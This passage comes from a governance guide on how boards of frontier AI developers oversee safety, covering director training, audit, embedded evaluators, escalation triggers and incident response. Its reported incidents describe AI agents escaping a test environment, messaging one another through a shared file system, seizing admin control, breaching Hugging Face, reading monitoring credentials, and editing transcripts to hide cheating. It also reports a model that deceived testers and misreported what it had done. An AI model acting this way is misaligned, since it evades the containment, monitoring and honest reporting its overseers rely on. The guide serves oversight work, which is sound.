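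Two hours of using a model can correct both exaggerated and outdated ideas of what it can do. McKinsey recommends that directors use AI in their personal lives and to prepare for meetings, but put company information into it only in ways the general counsel has approved. That caution is justified, because privacy, confidentiality and use of data were the most common complaint about AI in the *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) by OnBoard, which sells software to boards. In that survey, 38% of respondents said these concerns had made their boards less effective. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) reports that most respondents to a Deloitte survey were unsure whether their directors used AI tools at all.

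A finished product can also mislead directors about safety. A director who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon and gets a refusal learns only that it refused one clumsy request. The company's testers should run the session instead. They can give the model the same harmless but normally blocked request with its safeguards on and off, then take directors through the log of an agent that left its test environment.

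Directors need about two hours with safety staff, with no other executives in the room. Staff can explain which tests they trust least and what they would do with another month. These sessions fail when management picks the staff, or when staff fear that a frank answer will damage their careers. Each engineer sees only part of the company, so directors should hear from several before concluding that a problem is widespread.

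Outside evaluators and critics can cover things that insiders take for granted, but a talk by someone who has seen only the company's public documents may not help directors judge the next release. A useful session takes two or three hours with reading. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors suggests in MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance* that a board could educate all its members, have an independent AI expert report to it regularly, or do both. Only 36% of Deloitte's respondents said their boards regularly brought in outside specialists.

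In a tabletop exercise, directors and executives spend about three hours talking through an invented emergency and discussing it afterwards. The method is now common in cybersecurity. Lion Specialty's *How Fortune 100 companies are disclosing AI risk* reports that 58% of those companies disclose such exercises, up from 3% in 2019. An exercise can reveal that nobody has the safety chief's telephone number, or that directors go quiet when the chief executive sounds certain. Directors learn very little if management writes the script and has already prepared a solution to every problem in it.

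A board that can use only two methods should probably choose the private session and the simulated crisis, because the others are easier to sit through passively. But directors would get little from either without a few hours of basic instruction first.

### Whether training changes what directors do

There seems to be no study of whether teaching directors about AI safety changes the questions they ask or the decisions they make. The closest evidence comes from the studies of boards and cybersecurity, but those studies concern expertise that directors gained through degrees and careers, so they don't show that a course would help.

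Surveys can't fill the gap. Protiviti found that 63% of organisations reporting high returns from AI discussed it at every board meeting, compared with 13% of those reporting low returns. Sneider concludes that boards that discuss AI at every meeting are 4.8 times as likely to achieve high returns. The arithmetic is right, but respondents judged their own returns. As with the MIT findings on profits, the success may have come before the frequent discussions, and the survey offers almost no evidence about safety.

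A randomized study of director training would be fairly easy to run. Several companies could randomly assign half their directors to take a course in the spring and the other half in the autumn. In the summer, all the directors would read the same flawed safety report, and researchers would compare the problems each group noticed. Directors on the same board would talk to one another, which would shrink the difference between the groups, but the result would still be better evidence than a survey of how confident directors feel.

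Until someone runs such a study, the case for training rests mainly on common sense. A director who has never heard that a model may behave differently when it is being tested is unlikely to ask about it. But a director who heard about it once, eight months before a tense meeting, may not ask either.

### Who chooses the teachers

At most companies, managers may not know much about AI themselves. In a 2023 NACD poll, only 10% of directors called their management teams very or extremely proficient in AI (MacLellan, 2023, *Boards share their key concern as A.I. race heats up*). Directors quoted in the *2026 Directors Dialogue Digest* (Drexel LeBow, 2026) still described boards and management as learning about AI at the same time. The problem is different at frontier developers, where managers understand the models very well but want the board to approve their plans.

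BCG's Julie Bedard advises chief executives to "personally lead an AI upskilling session" if they think their boards know too little, according to EME Outlook's *Boston Consulting Group Survey Finds CEOs and Boards Divided*. This could work well at a company deciding which software to buy, but at a frontier developer, the chief executive would be teaching directors how to judge his or her own decisions. The chief executive could accurately describe how quickly staff contained an escaped agent without mentioning that a tester had asked for better isolation a month earlier.

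Outsiders can be good teachers, but they have their own interests, and directors need to know what those are. The firms that publish surveys about how little boards know also sell advice to boards. Robert Maciejko, who co-wrote the CLS Blue Sky Blog article, founded the Board AI Institute, and one of his three co-writers co-leads an AI practice at an executive search firm. A campaigner may want the company to stop building frontier models, while an academic may depend on it for research funding or computing power. An external evaluator may hope for another contract, or may need the company's approval to publish, as METR did with OpenAI.

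The board's safety committee should choose the teachers and pay any outside teachers from its own budget. Management should teach the parts it knows best and correct factual errors in other people's material, but it should not be able to remove a speaker or edit the slides. Each outside teacher should begin by telling the directors who funds their work, what they want the company to do and what the company did not let them see.

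A committee can also choose badly, for example by inviting only people who share its chair's opinions. One remedy is to ask management and the safety team to each nominate a well-informed person they disagree with. If management can't name anyone, it may not have considered opposing views seriously.

### A first-year programme

The programme in the table takes each director 20 hours, or 200 hours for a board of ten. A director who spends a tenth of their board time, about 24 hours a year, on AI safety would have only four hours left for oversight, so the board will have to find extra time in the first year. Teaching with the company's real documents helps, because directors then learn and oversee at the same time.

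| Month | Session | Teacher | Material | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First test, which each director does alone | External evaluator | An invented release proposal with eight serious gaps | 1 |
| 1 | How the company builds, tests and releases models | Heads of the AI laboratory and of safety testing | The safety framework and a one-page chart of who decides what | 2 |
| 2 | The main severe risks and the disputes about them | Two outside researchers who disagree | An hour's reading, half chosen by each researcher | 3 |
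| 3 | Models in use | The company's testers | A model with safeguards on and off, and the log of an agent that misbehaved | 2 |
| 5 | How to read test results | External evaluator | A recent system card and the full test reports behind it | 3 |
| 6 | Private meeting with safety staff | Five employees whom the committee chooses | A page from each on what worries them most | 2 |
| 8 | The case against the company's approach | An outside critic, then an executive who replies | The critic's written argument and management's written answer | 2 |
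| 10 | Simulated crisis | Outside facilitator | A script that management has not seen | 3 |
| 12 | Second test, followed by a discussion of the results | External evaluator | A different release proposal with eight new gaps | 2 |

Directors who are also executives should attend everything except the private meeting. They should take the tests too, because an executive who runs advertising or finance may know no more about misalignment than an outside director. Members of the safety committee will need more than 20 hours and could spend the extra time reading complete evaluations with their own adviser.

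The crisis script could start on a Friday evening, when staff discover that an unreleased model has obtained passwords to another company's servers. The chief executive wants to keep training because a pause would cost $30 million, but the head of safety wants to stop. Two directors are on planes, and the first damage estimate turns out to be wrong. The facilitator should note whether anyone asks how staff know the model has stopped.

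The tests measure whether directors notice what a proposal leaves out. One proposal might report 300 tests that found no problems without stating how many different prompts the testers used, or describe safeguards that nobody had tried on the final version of the model. Five directors should start with one of the two proposals and five with the other, then swap at the end of the year. Otherwise, scores could rise just because the second proposal was easier. The proposals should also contain some sound evidence, and directors should lose marks for objecting to it, because someone who objected to everything would otherwise get full marks.

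If ten directors each look for eight gaps, they can find up to 80 in total. A rise from 24 in the first test to 48 in the second would very probably mean the programme had taught them something, but a rise from 24 to 30 could easily be luck.

Directors who score well may still not speak up when a launch is at stake. Six months later, the committee's adviser should check the minutes for times when a director asked for evidence that was not in the papers, and see what happened next. The adviser should not count questions, because directors could raise the count by asking trivial ones. If directors found most of the gaps in the test but asked for no further evidence in real meetings, more lessons are unlikely to help. The chair should find out whether the papers arrive too late to read, or whether directors are reluctant to challenge the chief executive in front of colleagues.

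## Get reliable safety information to the board

Even directors who know what to ask can't ask about a warning they never receive. Directors of a frontier developer get most of their information from executives, who may leave something out through optimism or lack of time as easily as through dishonesty. The board therefore needs several independent sources, so that a problem missing from one may appear in another.

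### The three lines model

Most listed companies, and banks especially, divide risk management among three groups, which the Institute of Internal Auditors calls lines. The first line builds and sells the product and runs the controls on it. The second line supports the first and challenges its work. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board independently of the managers it tests.

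Suppose a company uses software to watch its AI agents and alert staff when one does something suspicious. The engineers who run the software are the first line. A risk team in the second line decides what the software must catch and tests it by planting fake misbehaviour. Internal audit checks who chose the fake cases and whether anyone reads the alerts at weekends. If the risk team reports that monitoring caught 46 of 50 planted cases, and the auditors discover that the engineers had the list beforehand, the directors learn that the result is very weak evidence of how well the monitoring works.

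Google has several second-line groups. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates projects against the company's AI principles, and Google (2026) describes expert reviews that check safeguards before launch. These reviewers can challenge a product team, but they are part of management.

Whether the internal team that the Accord requires works as a third line depends on who sets its budget and its leader's pay. If the head of the AI laboratory sets both, the team is closer to a second line.

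### The argument for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that a developer's safety tests can be unreliable without anyone noticing. The company may never have run the right test, or its lab results may not hold in real use. The people who evaluate a model are often those who built it and want to release it. Most tests also show what a model does but not why, which is a serious weakness if the model can deceive its testers.

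An internal auditor could examine how the company chose its tests, find out what other developers test for, and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results. The auditor could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Schuett worries that staff might comply with it only superficially, because a pause in development would be extremely expensive and everyone involved therefore has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

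A chief risk officer would then tell directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit would tell them how much to trust that estimate.

Schuett found no public sign that leading developers had an internal audit function at the time he wrote. That may have changed, particularly since six companies signed the Accord. He cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. As with board committees, the association may arise because well-run companies are more likely to invest in auditors. The fraud findings also may not carry over to AI, because fraud is easier to define than misalignment.

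Schuett acknowledges that auditors would annoy busy researchers and could delay a release by weeks or months. He adds that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and that nobody has yet developed a method for auditing frontier AI. He suggests hiring a mix of professional auditors and AI governance experts, then teaching the auditors about AI and the governance experts how to audit. A company could also lend its audit team a researcher from the laboratory, but that researcher may soon return to working for the people whose tests they have just criticised.

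Senior managers can also gain informal influence over internal audit. The head of audit may formally report to the board but hope that the chief executive will offer them a better job. The board committee can reduce this risk by setting the head of audit's pay itself.

Directors should worry that an audit could give them false assurance. Schuett mentions in a footnote the concern that an organisation can care more about being seen to be audited than about the substance of the audit. Suppose an auditor confirms that staff ran all 12 tests the safety framework requires and rates the process "satisfactory". If none of the tests could detect a model that hides its abilities, directors who read "satisfactory" as "safe" would be worse informed than before. Auditors should therefore state in every report what they could not test. With that addition, Schuett's case for an audit team is persuasive,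 because the team costs little compared with training a frontier model.

### Other ways for a warning to arrive

A head of safety testing who reports to the board committee can raise a problem without first persuading the chief executive. But the head can also keep information from the board. For example, a head who has approved a test may not want directors to hear from a junior colleague who thinks it was useless. Committee members should therefore occasionally speak to people two levels below the head.

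Private sessions without the chief executive work best when they happen at every meeting. If the safety chief has to ask for one, the chief executive will know from the request that something is wrong. Directors can use these sessions to ask what management's presentation left out.

Under California's SB 53, anonymous staff reports only have to reach directors once a quarter. Directors could wait up to three months to hear of a complaint, and management may summarise it in its own favour. A board can go further and ask that each report go to the committee chair, in the employee's own words, at the same time as it goes to management.

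Schuett suggests internal audit as a contact for whistleblowers. He imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer. The engineer might trust an auditor who doesn't work for the research lead, and telling an internal auditor keeps dangerous technical details inside the company. Anonymity alone offers limited protection, because if only four people ran a test, the research lead can probably guess which of them complained. The committee should therefore review any dismissal or demotion of someone who has raised a safety concern under their own name.

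Directors should also receive the full reports that staff write under the safety framework, and receive them before a release. Public versions can leave out information that directors need, as Anthropic's public estimate of its research acceleration did. Because full reports are long, directors may skip important pages, so the committee can ask the lead author to mark the five pages he or she would least want directors to skip.

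### Google moves its AI responsibility team

A safety team's place in the company affects what it can find out. In September 2026, Google moved its AI responsibility team into its global affairs division. The team had tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect their users. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, which saw an internal email and message board discussions.

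Some of the team feared they would lose access to the work of Gemini's developers and find it harder to know what to investigate. Several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused. Google denied that the change would harm its safety work. It said many of its teams work on AI safety, and that by bringing the responsibility teams together "we're strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

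Google gave nearly the opposite reason for an earlier reorganisation. In 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that Responsible AI teams in its research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The two moves may not have involved the same people, but if being close to the models was valuable in 2024, Google should explain how the team will do its job without that.

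Keeping the testing team in the laboratory also has a drawback, because the executives who want to launch a model would control the careers of the people testing it. Global affairs is a questionable alternative because its work includes lobbying, and a lobbyist would rather not have to explain a colleague's alarming test result to a regulator. Alphabet's directors could check Google's reply by comparing how many models the team examined before launch, and how long it waited for access, in the six months before the move and the six months after.

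### Evaluators inside the company

External evaluators are outside bodies that test a company's models or safety controls. Embedded evaluators do this from inside the company over weeks or months. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Anthropic started by giving employee-level access to METR, the nonprofit that had already reviewed its risk reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's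 approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. METR will look for misalignment in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

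The table compares the most extensive arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
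| Talking to staff | As a colleague would, outside the excluded subjects | Pre-approved staff; with anyone else, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Using what staff say | Same redaction rules | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

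The last row matters most to a board. Apollo could not publish an engineer's claim that a manager cut a test short if OpenAI declined to confirm it and no log recorded it. Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined, which would at least give directors a reason to ask.

Critics think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, adds in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often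 approve individual members of the assessors' teams. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) takes the fairest view. It welcomes the assessors as credible and credits OpenAI for admitting them when nobody forced it to, but insists that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

Six people can't examine everything, even with employee-level access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responded that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects such reactions). METR, which is there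 by invitation, also lacks the legal powers of bank examiners. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI, with so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong.

### How to engage an evaluator

The board committee should write the question the evaluator answers. "Could a model leave our test environment without anyone noticing?" is a better question than "Do our controls operate as intended?", which is roughly the question in the Accord. The evaluator should be free to follow an unexpected finding and should list what it did not examine. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, so a good result would be little evidence about the others.

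The contract should name the models, records and staff the evaluator can access, and allow private interviews. If the company refuses a request, an executive should explain why in writing and send the committee a copy. In October METR proposed that developers permit private interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

Payment is harder to arrange. If management pays the evaluator and can choose another next year, the evaluator has a reason to be gentle. The committee can pay a fixed fee from its own budget, appoint the evaluator for two or three years, and forbid it to sell the company other services. Anthropic's conditions rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment from developers, but it still needs their permission to do its work. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment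 resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire reportedly declined.

The committee should get the evaluator's unedited report at the same time as management. Management can correct errors and disagree in a separate document. Directors have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so the reasons for redacting public reports, which are to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers, don't justify giving directors an edited version.

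An evaluator's right to publish helps directors as well as the public, because managers are less likely to hide a finding that will be published anyway. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more flexible. A reasonable contract would let the evaluator publish without the company's approval, allow redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, and give the company perhaps 45 days to fix a dangerous flaw before publication.

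### Missing standards and a planned standards body

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord has no rules on assessors' qualifications or independence, so two companies could both keep its promise of an external assessment but get very different scrutiny. An assessor could even review controls it had helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on assessors' work, and notes that technical evaluators and professional auditors each lack some of the other's skills.

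Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if standards favoured accredited firms, but her criticisms of the Accord are still correct. A committee could deal with this conflict of interest by writing down the qualifications it requires before it hears from any firm that wants the work.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set practical benchmarks for the companies' safety commitments and help developers test models before release, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The companies are also considering whether it should assess models itself. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the laboratories originally wanted federal oversight and now plan to model the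 new body on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf.

The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, but The Information reports that the AI body would have no government oversight. The three companies could therefore set benchmarks they already meet. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that companies should solve safety themselves as an engineering problem. Directors should treat any shared benchmark as a minimum.

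### A one-page quarterly report

A committee that receives hundreds of pages from testers, auditors and evaluators also needs a page that shows what has changed. The sample below is for an invented developer. An escalation trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that requires management to inform the board within a set time. The times in the sample are how long management has to inform the committee chair.

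| Measure | This quarter (last quarter) | Escalation trigger | How to make it look good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in internal use without a full safety assessment | 1 (0) | Any model used this way for over 14 days: 2 days | Call a new model a minor update |
| Dangerous-capability result closest to its threshold | Cyber, at 82% of the threshold score (71%) | 90%, or staff cannot rule out that the model has crossed it: 2 days | Test with less effort, or raise the threshold |
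| Expert attacks that got past the weapons filters | 3 of 400 (9 of 400) | A repeatable attack on a released model: 24 hours | Reuse attacks that the filters already block |
| Times a model acted outside its permissions | 4 (2) | Any intrusion into another organisation's systems: 12 hours | Monitor less, or record incidents as software bugs |
| Longest delay before staff noticed one | 31 hours (9 hours) | Over 72 hours: 2 days | Start the clock at the first alert, not the first bad action |
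| Planted misbehaviour that monitoring caught | 43 of 50 (46 of 50) | Fewer than 40: 1 week | Plant obvious cases, or warn the engineers |
| Serious audit findings past their deadline | 3 (1) | Any more than 60 days late: 1 week | Extend the deadline, or downgrade the finding |
| Staff safety concerns unresolved after 30 days | 2 of 6 (0 of 5) | Any concern about an executive, or claim of retaliation: 24 hours, bypassing management | Close cases without investigating them |
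| Evaluators' requests that the company refused | 2 of 31 (0 of 24) | Any refusal that prevents a conclusion: 2 days | Persuade evaluators informally not to ask |
| Testing time before the latest release, out of the time testers requested | 12 of 20 days (18 of 20) | Less than 75%: before the release | Hint that testers should request less |

The last measure has reached its trigger level because testers got only 60% of the time they asked for, so management should have told the chair before the release. If the chair first learned this from the quarterly report, management has broken the rule, and the committee should find out why before discussing anything else on the page.

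Directors learn more by reading related measures together. The number of incidents rose from two to four. Better monitoring is unlikely to explain the rise, because staff took longer to notice incidents and monitoring caught slightly fewer planted cases (43, down from 46, though that drop is small enough to be chance). The weapons filters seem to have improved, unless the experts were less skilled this time or had fewer hours.

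Internal audit should compile the page and name the person responsible for each figure. Management can comment on the figures but not change them. If a definition changes, the page should show results under both the old and new definitions for a year. Executives' bonuses should not depend on these measures, because executives could then use the last column to find ways to increase their pay.

Schuett warns that directors can suffer "assurance fatigue" when several groups report separately, and recommends common terms and integrated reports. But whoever integrates the reports may smooth over disagreements. The integrated report should therefore end with two or three sentences each from the head of safety testing and the external evaluator, in their own words, on where they disagree with management.

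The committee also has to decide how sensitive the triggers should be. If each of the ten triggers had an independent 10% chance of going off in a given quarter, at least one would go off in about 65% of quarters, so directors should expect alerts and respond to most of them with a phone call rather than treat them as crises. At the same rate, the chance of a whole year without an alert is only about 1.5%. A committee that has heard nothing for a year should ask internal audit to check whether management has been applying the triggers. If management has, the committee should make them more sensitive.

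## Decide on training runs and releases, and respond to incidents

When an escalation trigger goes off, directors should decide whether to release the model. They also need a say in which training runs and tests go ahead, and in when work restarts after an accident. A board that voted only on releases would not have considered the model mainly responsible for the best-known AI break-in of 2026, because it was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

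### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier chances to notice the problem.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared file system as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the file system crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the system offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

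The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, about eight weeks after the internal team's first observations, OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The signals were harder to recognise at the time, because suspicious activity during a hacking test can look like the test working as planned. But a team had seen the message board in May, and the leaders handling the July outage did not understand its significance. An escalation trigger would have helped only if that team had recognised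 what it saw and passed it on.

OpenAI (2026) said in its public statement on the incident that the board-level Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on the new controls. The statement does not give the date of the committee's first briefing or indicate whether its members had heard about the earlier alerts.

### Other break-ins

OpenAI's agents also accessed an Australian government portal with Medicare (public health insurance) data. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* describes the portal as a health care statistics site. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says OpenAI seemingly did not tell Australian officials about the access for weeks.

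Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta disclosed a break-in during its own testing in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. ITPro traces misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to one outside testing firm, Irregular. A board's rules on testing therefore need to cover contractors too.

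| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When outsiders were told | What is public about the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July, after warning signs from May | 20 July, when it linked the attack to its agents | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | The safety committee oversaw the review and received regular briefings |
| OpenAI and the Australian portal | Before 24 September | Unclear | Officials after an apparent delay of weeks; the public by 24 September | Jackson mentions no board role |
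| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | The public on 30 July | CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions the disclosure but no board role |
| Meta's tests | Before release of the model | By the time of its disclosure | The public in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack | Axios mentions no board role |

A news article that doesn't mention the board is not evidence that the directors did nothing. Companies can brief their directors without announcing it.

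### Pauses, a delay and a cancelled release

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI did this before it had established that Astra had those abilities.

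On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then the company had concluded that Astra met the critical threshold. It still planned to release the model, but at first only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

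These precautions were expensive. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its own post that day, OpenAI named the attack as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. A board should record why work has stopped, because otherwise nobody can tell when the reason no longer applies.

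OpenAI paused training in late September after agents had probed US government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that it was the second pause in three months. The Associated Press reported that training would resume when OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. That condition is weak unless the company specifies who must be confident and what evidence they need.

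On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. Jain said that a model that stays strictly within its instructions may also give up too easily, a problem on which GPT-6.1 Astra had improved. ITPro adds that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, where most known incidents began.

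Meta delayed its Muse agent earlier in the year to strengthen its security. Mark Zuckerberg said "we just did it as part of our day-to-day work", according to a Reuters article on MyJoyOnline. He is both chief executive and chairman, so it is unclear whether "we" includes the board.

It is also unclear who made OpenAI's decisions. The company's safety framework leaves release decisions to Sam Altman or someone he designates. Altman announced the August pause in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), and Jain explained the September decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but someone else may have made either decision.

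### Which decisions should reach directors

The division of responsibilities below leaves routine releases to management, because directors who had to vote on every update would soon approve them without reading the papers. It also covers models that only employees use.

| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| An update that testers judge no more capable than the last fully assessed version | Management, which lists it in the quarterly report |
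| A frontier release with results well below every threshold and no objection from the head of safety testing or the external evaluator | Management, if no committee member objects after receiving the papers |
| A release or new internal use when a result is close to a threshold or staff cannot rule out that the model has crossed it | Safety committee |
| Any release that the head of safety testing or the external evaluator opposes, or that needs an exception to the safety framework | Safety committee |
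| Hacking tests with safeguards switched off | Committee sets the conditions once a year; management approves each test |
| Restarting work after a serious incident | Safety committee |
| A training run that uses at least four times as much computing as any before it | Full board, on the committee's advice |
| Publishing the weights of a frontier model | Full board |

The factor of four is arbitrary, and a company could choose another. The board should decide whether to approve the largest runs before they start, because managers who have spent a billion dollars on a model will be reluctant to leave it unused. Any approval should include conditions for stopping the run early.

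### Papers, opposition and options

Directors should receive the papers ten working days before the meeting and any late results two days before. If engineers change the model after the tests, the head of testing should state in writing which results still apply. The papers should include the full test reports and safety case, a list of tests that staff wanted but did not run, the external evaluator's own account, and management's estimate of what a delay would cost.

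Directors should also compare the new model with the one it would replace. Jackson points out that on the day OpenAI confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the already released GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The cancellation may still have been right, but directors who reject a new model may need to restrict the old one too.

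The executive who wants the release should present the case for it, and someone who actually opposes it should get equal time to reply, because a colleague who is only playing devil's advocate is easier to ignore. At OpenAI, the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, according to ETV Bharat. When leaders report to the same person, the committee should ask each of them separately whether they object. If nobody does, the committee's own adviser can present the strongest reasons for waiting. Each director should write down a provisional view before the chief executive speaks.

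Directors can approve part of a proposal or attach conditions to it. OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities to selected testers, and ITPro notes that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations. A board could also approve a model with tool use disabled, cap the number of users, or allow small training runs while delaying a large one. Approval can expire after 60 days unless the committee renews it. The Hugging Face attack showed that keeping a model inside the company is a weaker precaution than it appears.

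The minutes should record which papers the directors read, the options they considered, the opposing case, any evidence they asked for but did not get, and how each director voted and why. They should also name the person who will check each condition and the deadline for doing so. The next committee can use these records to see whether the directors' predictions were right.

### The first 72 hours after a serious incident

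The deadline for notifying the board of an incident should run from when staff first suspect it. If it runs from when they confirm it, a slow investigation can keep the board uninformed for weeks without anyone breaking a rule.

| Hours | Action | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Stop the agents involved and any similar work, without waiting for approval | On-call staff |
| 1–4 | Copy logs, messages and model versions to storage the agents cannot reach, and suspend routine deletion | Head of security |
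| By 12 | Telephone the committee chair with what is known, what is not, and what is still running | Head of safety testing |
| By 24 | Warn organisations that may be affected, and alert the authorities if lives are in danger | General counsel |
| By 36 | Choose outside investigators and write their questions | Committee chair |
| By 48 | Meet management, then safety staff without other executives | Safety committee |
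| By 72 | File any legal reports that are due, decide what to tell the public, and set conditions for restarting | Management and safety committee |

**Notice and containment.** The chair needs telephone numbers on paper, because a company whose agents have read its stored secrets can't assume that its email is private or that its monitoring still works. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, Axios reports. Directors also need to check any claim that an incident is contained. OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models, but it found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. Directors should ask for a list of every copy and the name of the person who confirmed that each had stopped.

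AI agents involved in an incident may have altered the records of it, so investigators need copies from systems that the agents could not change. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how some of OpenAI's agents modified transcripts of their own actions to hide their cheating. State officials may also want the records. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

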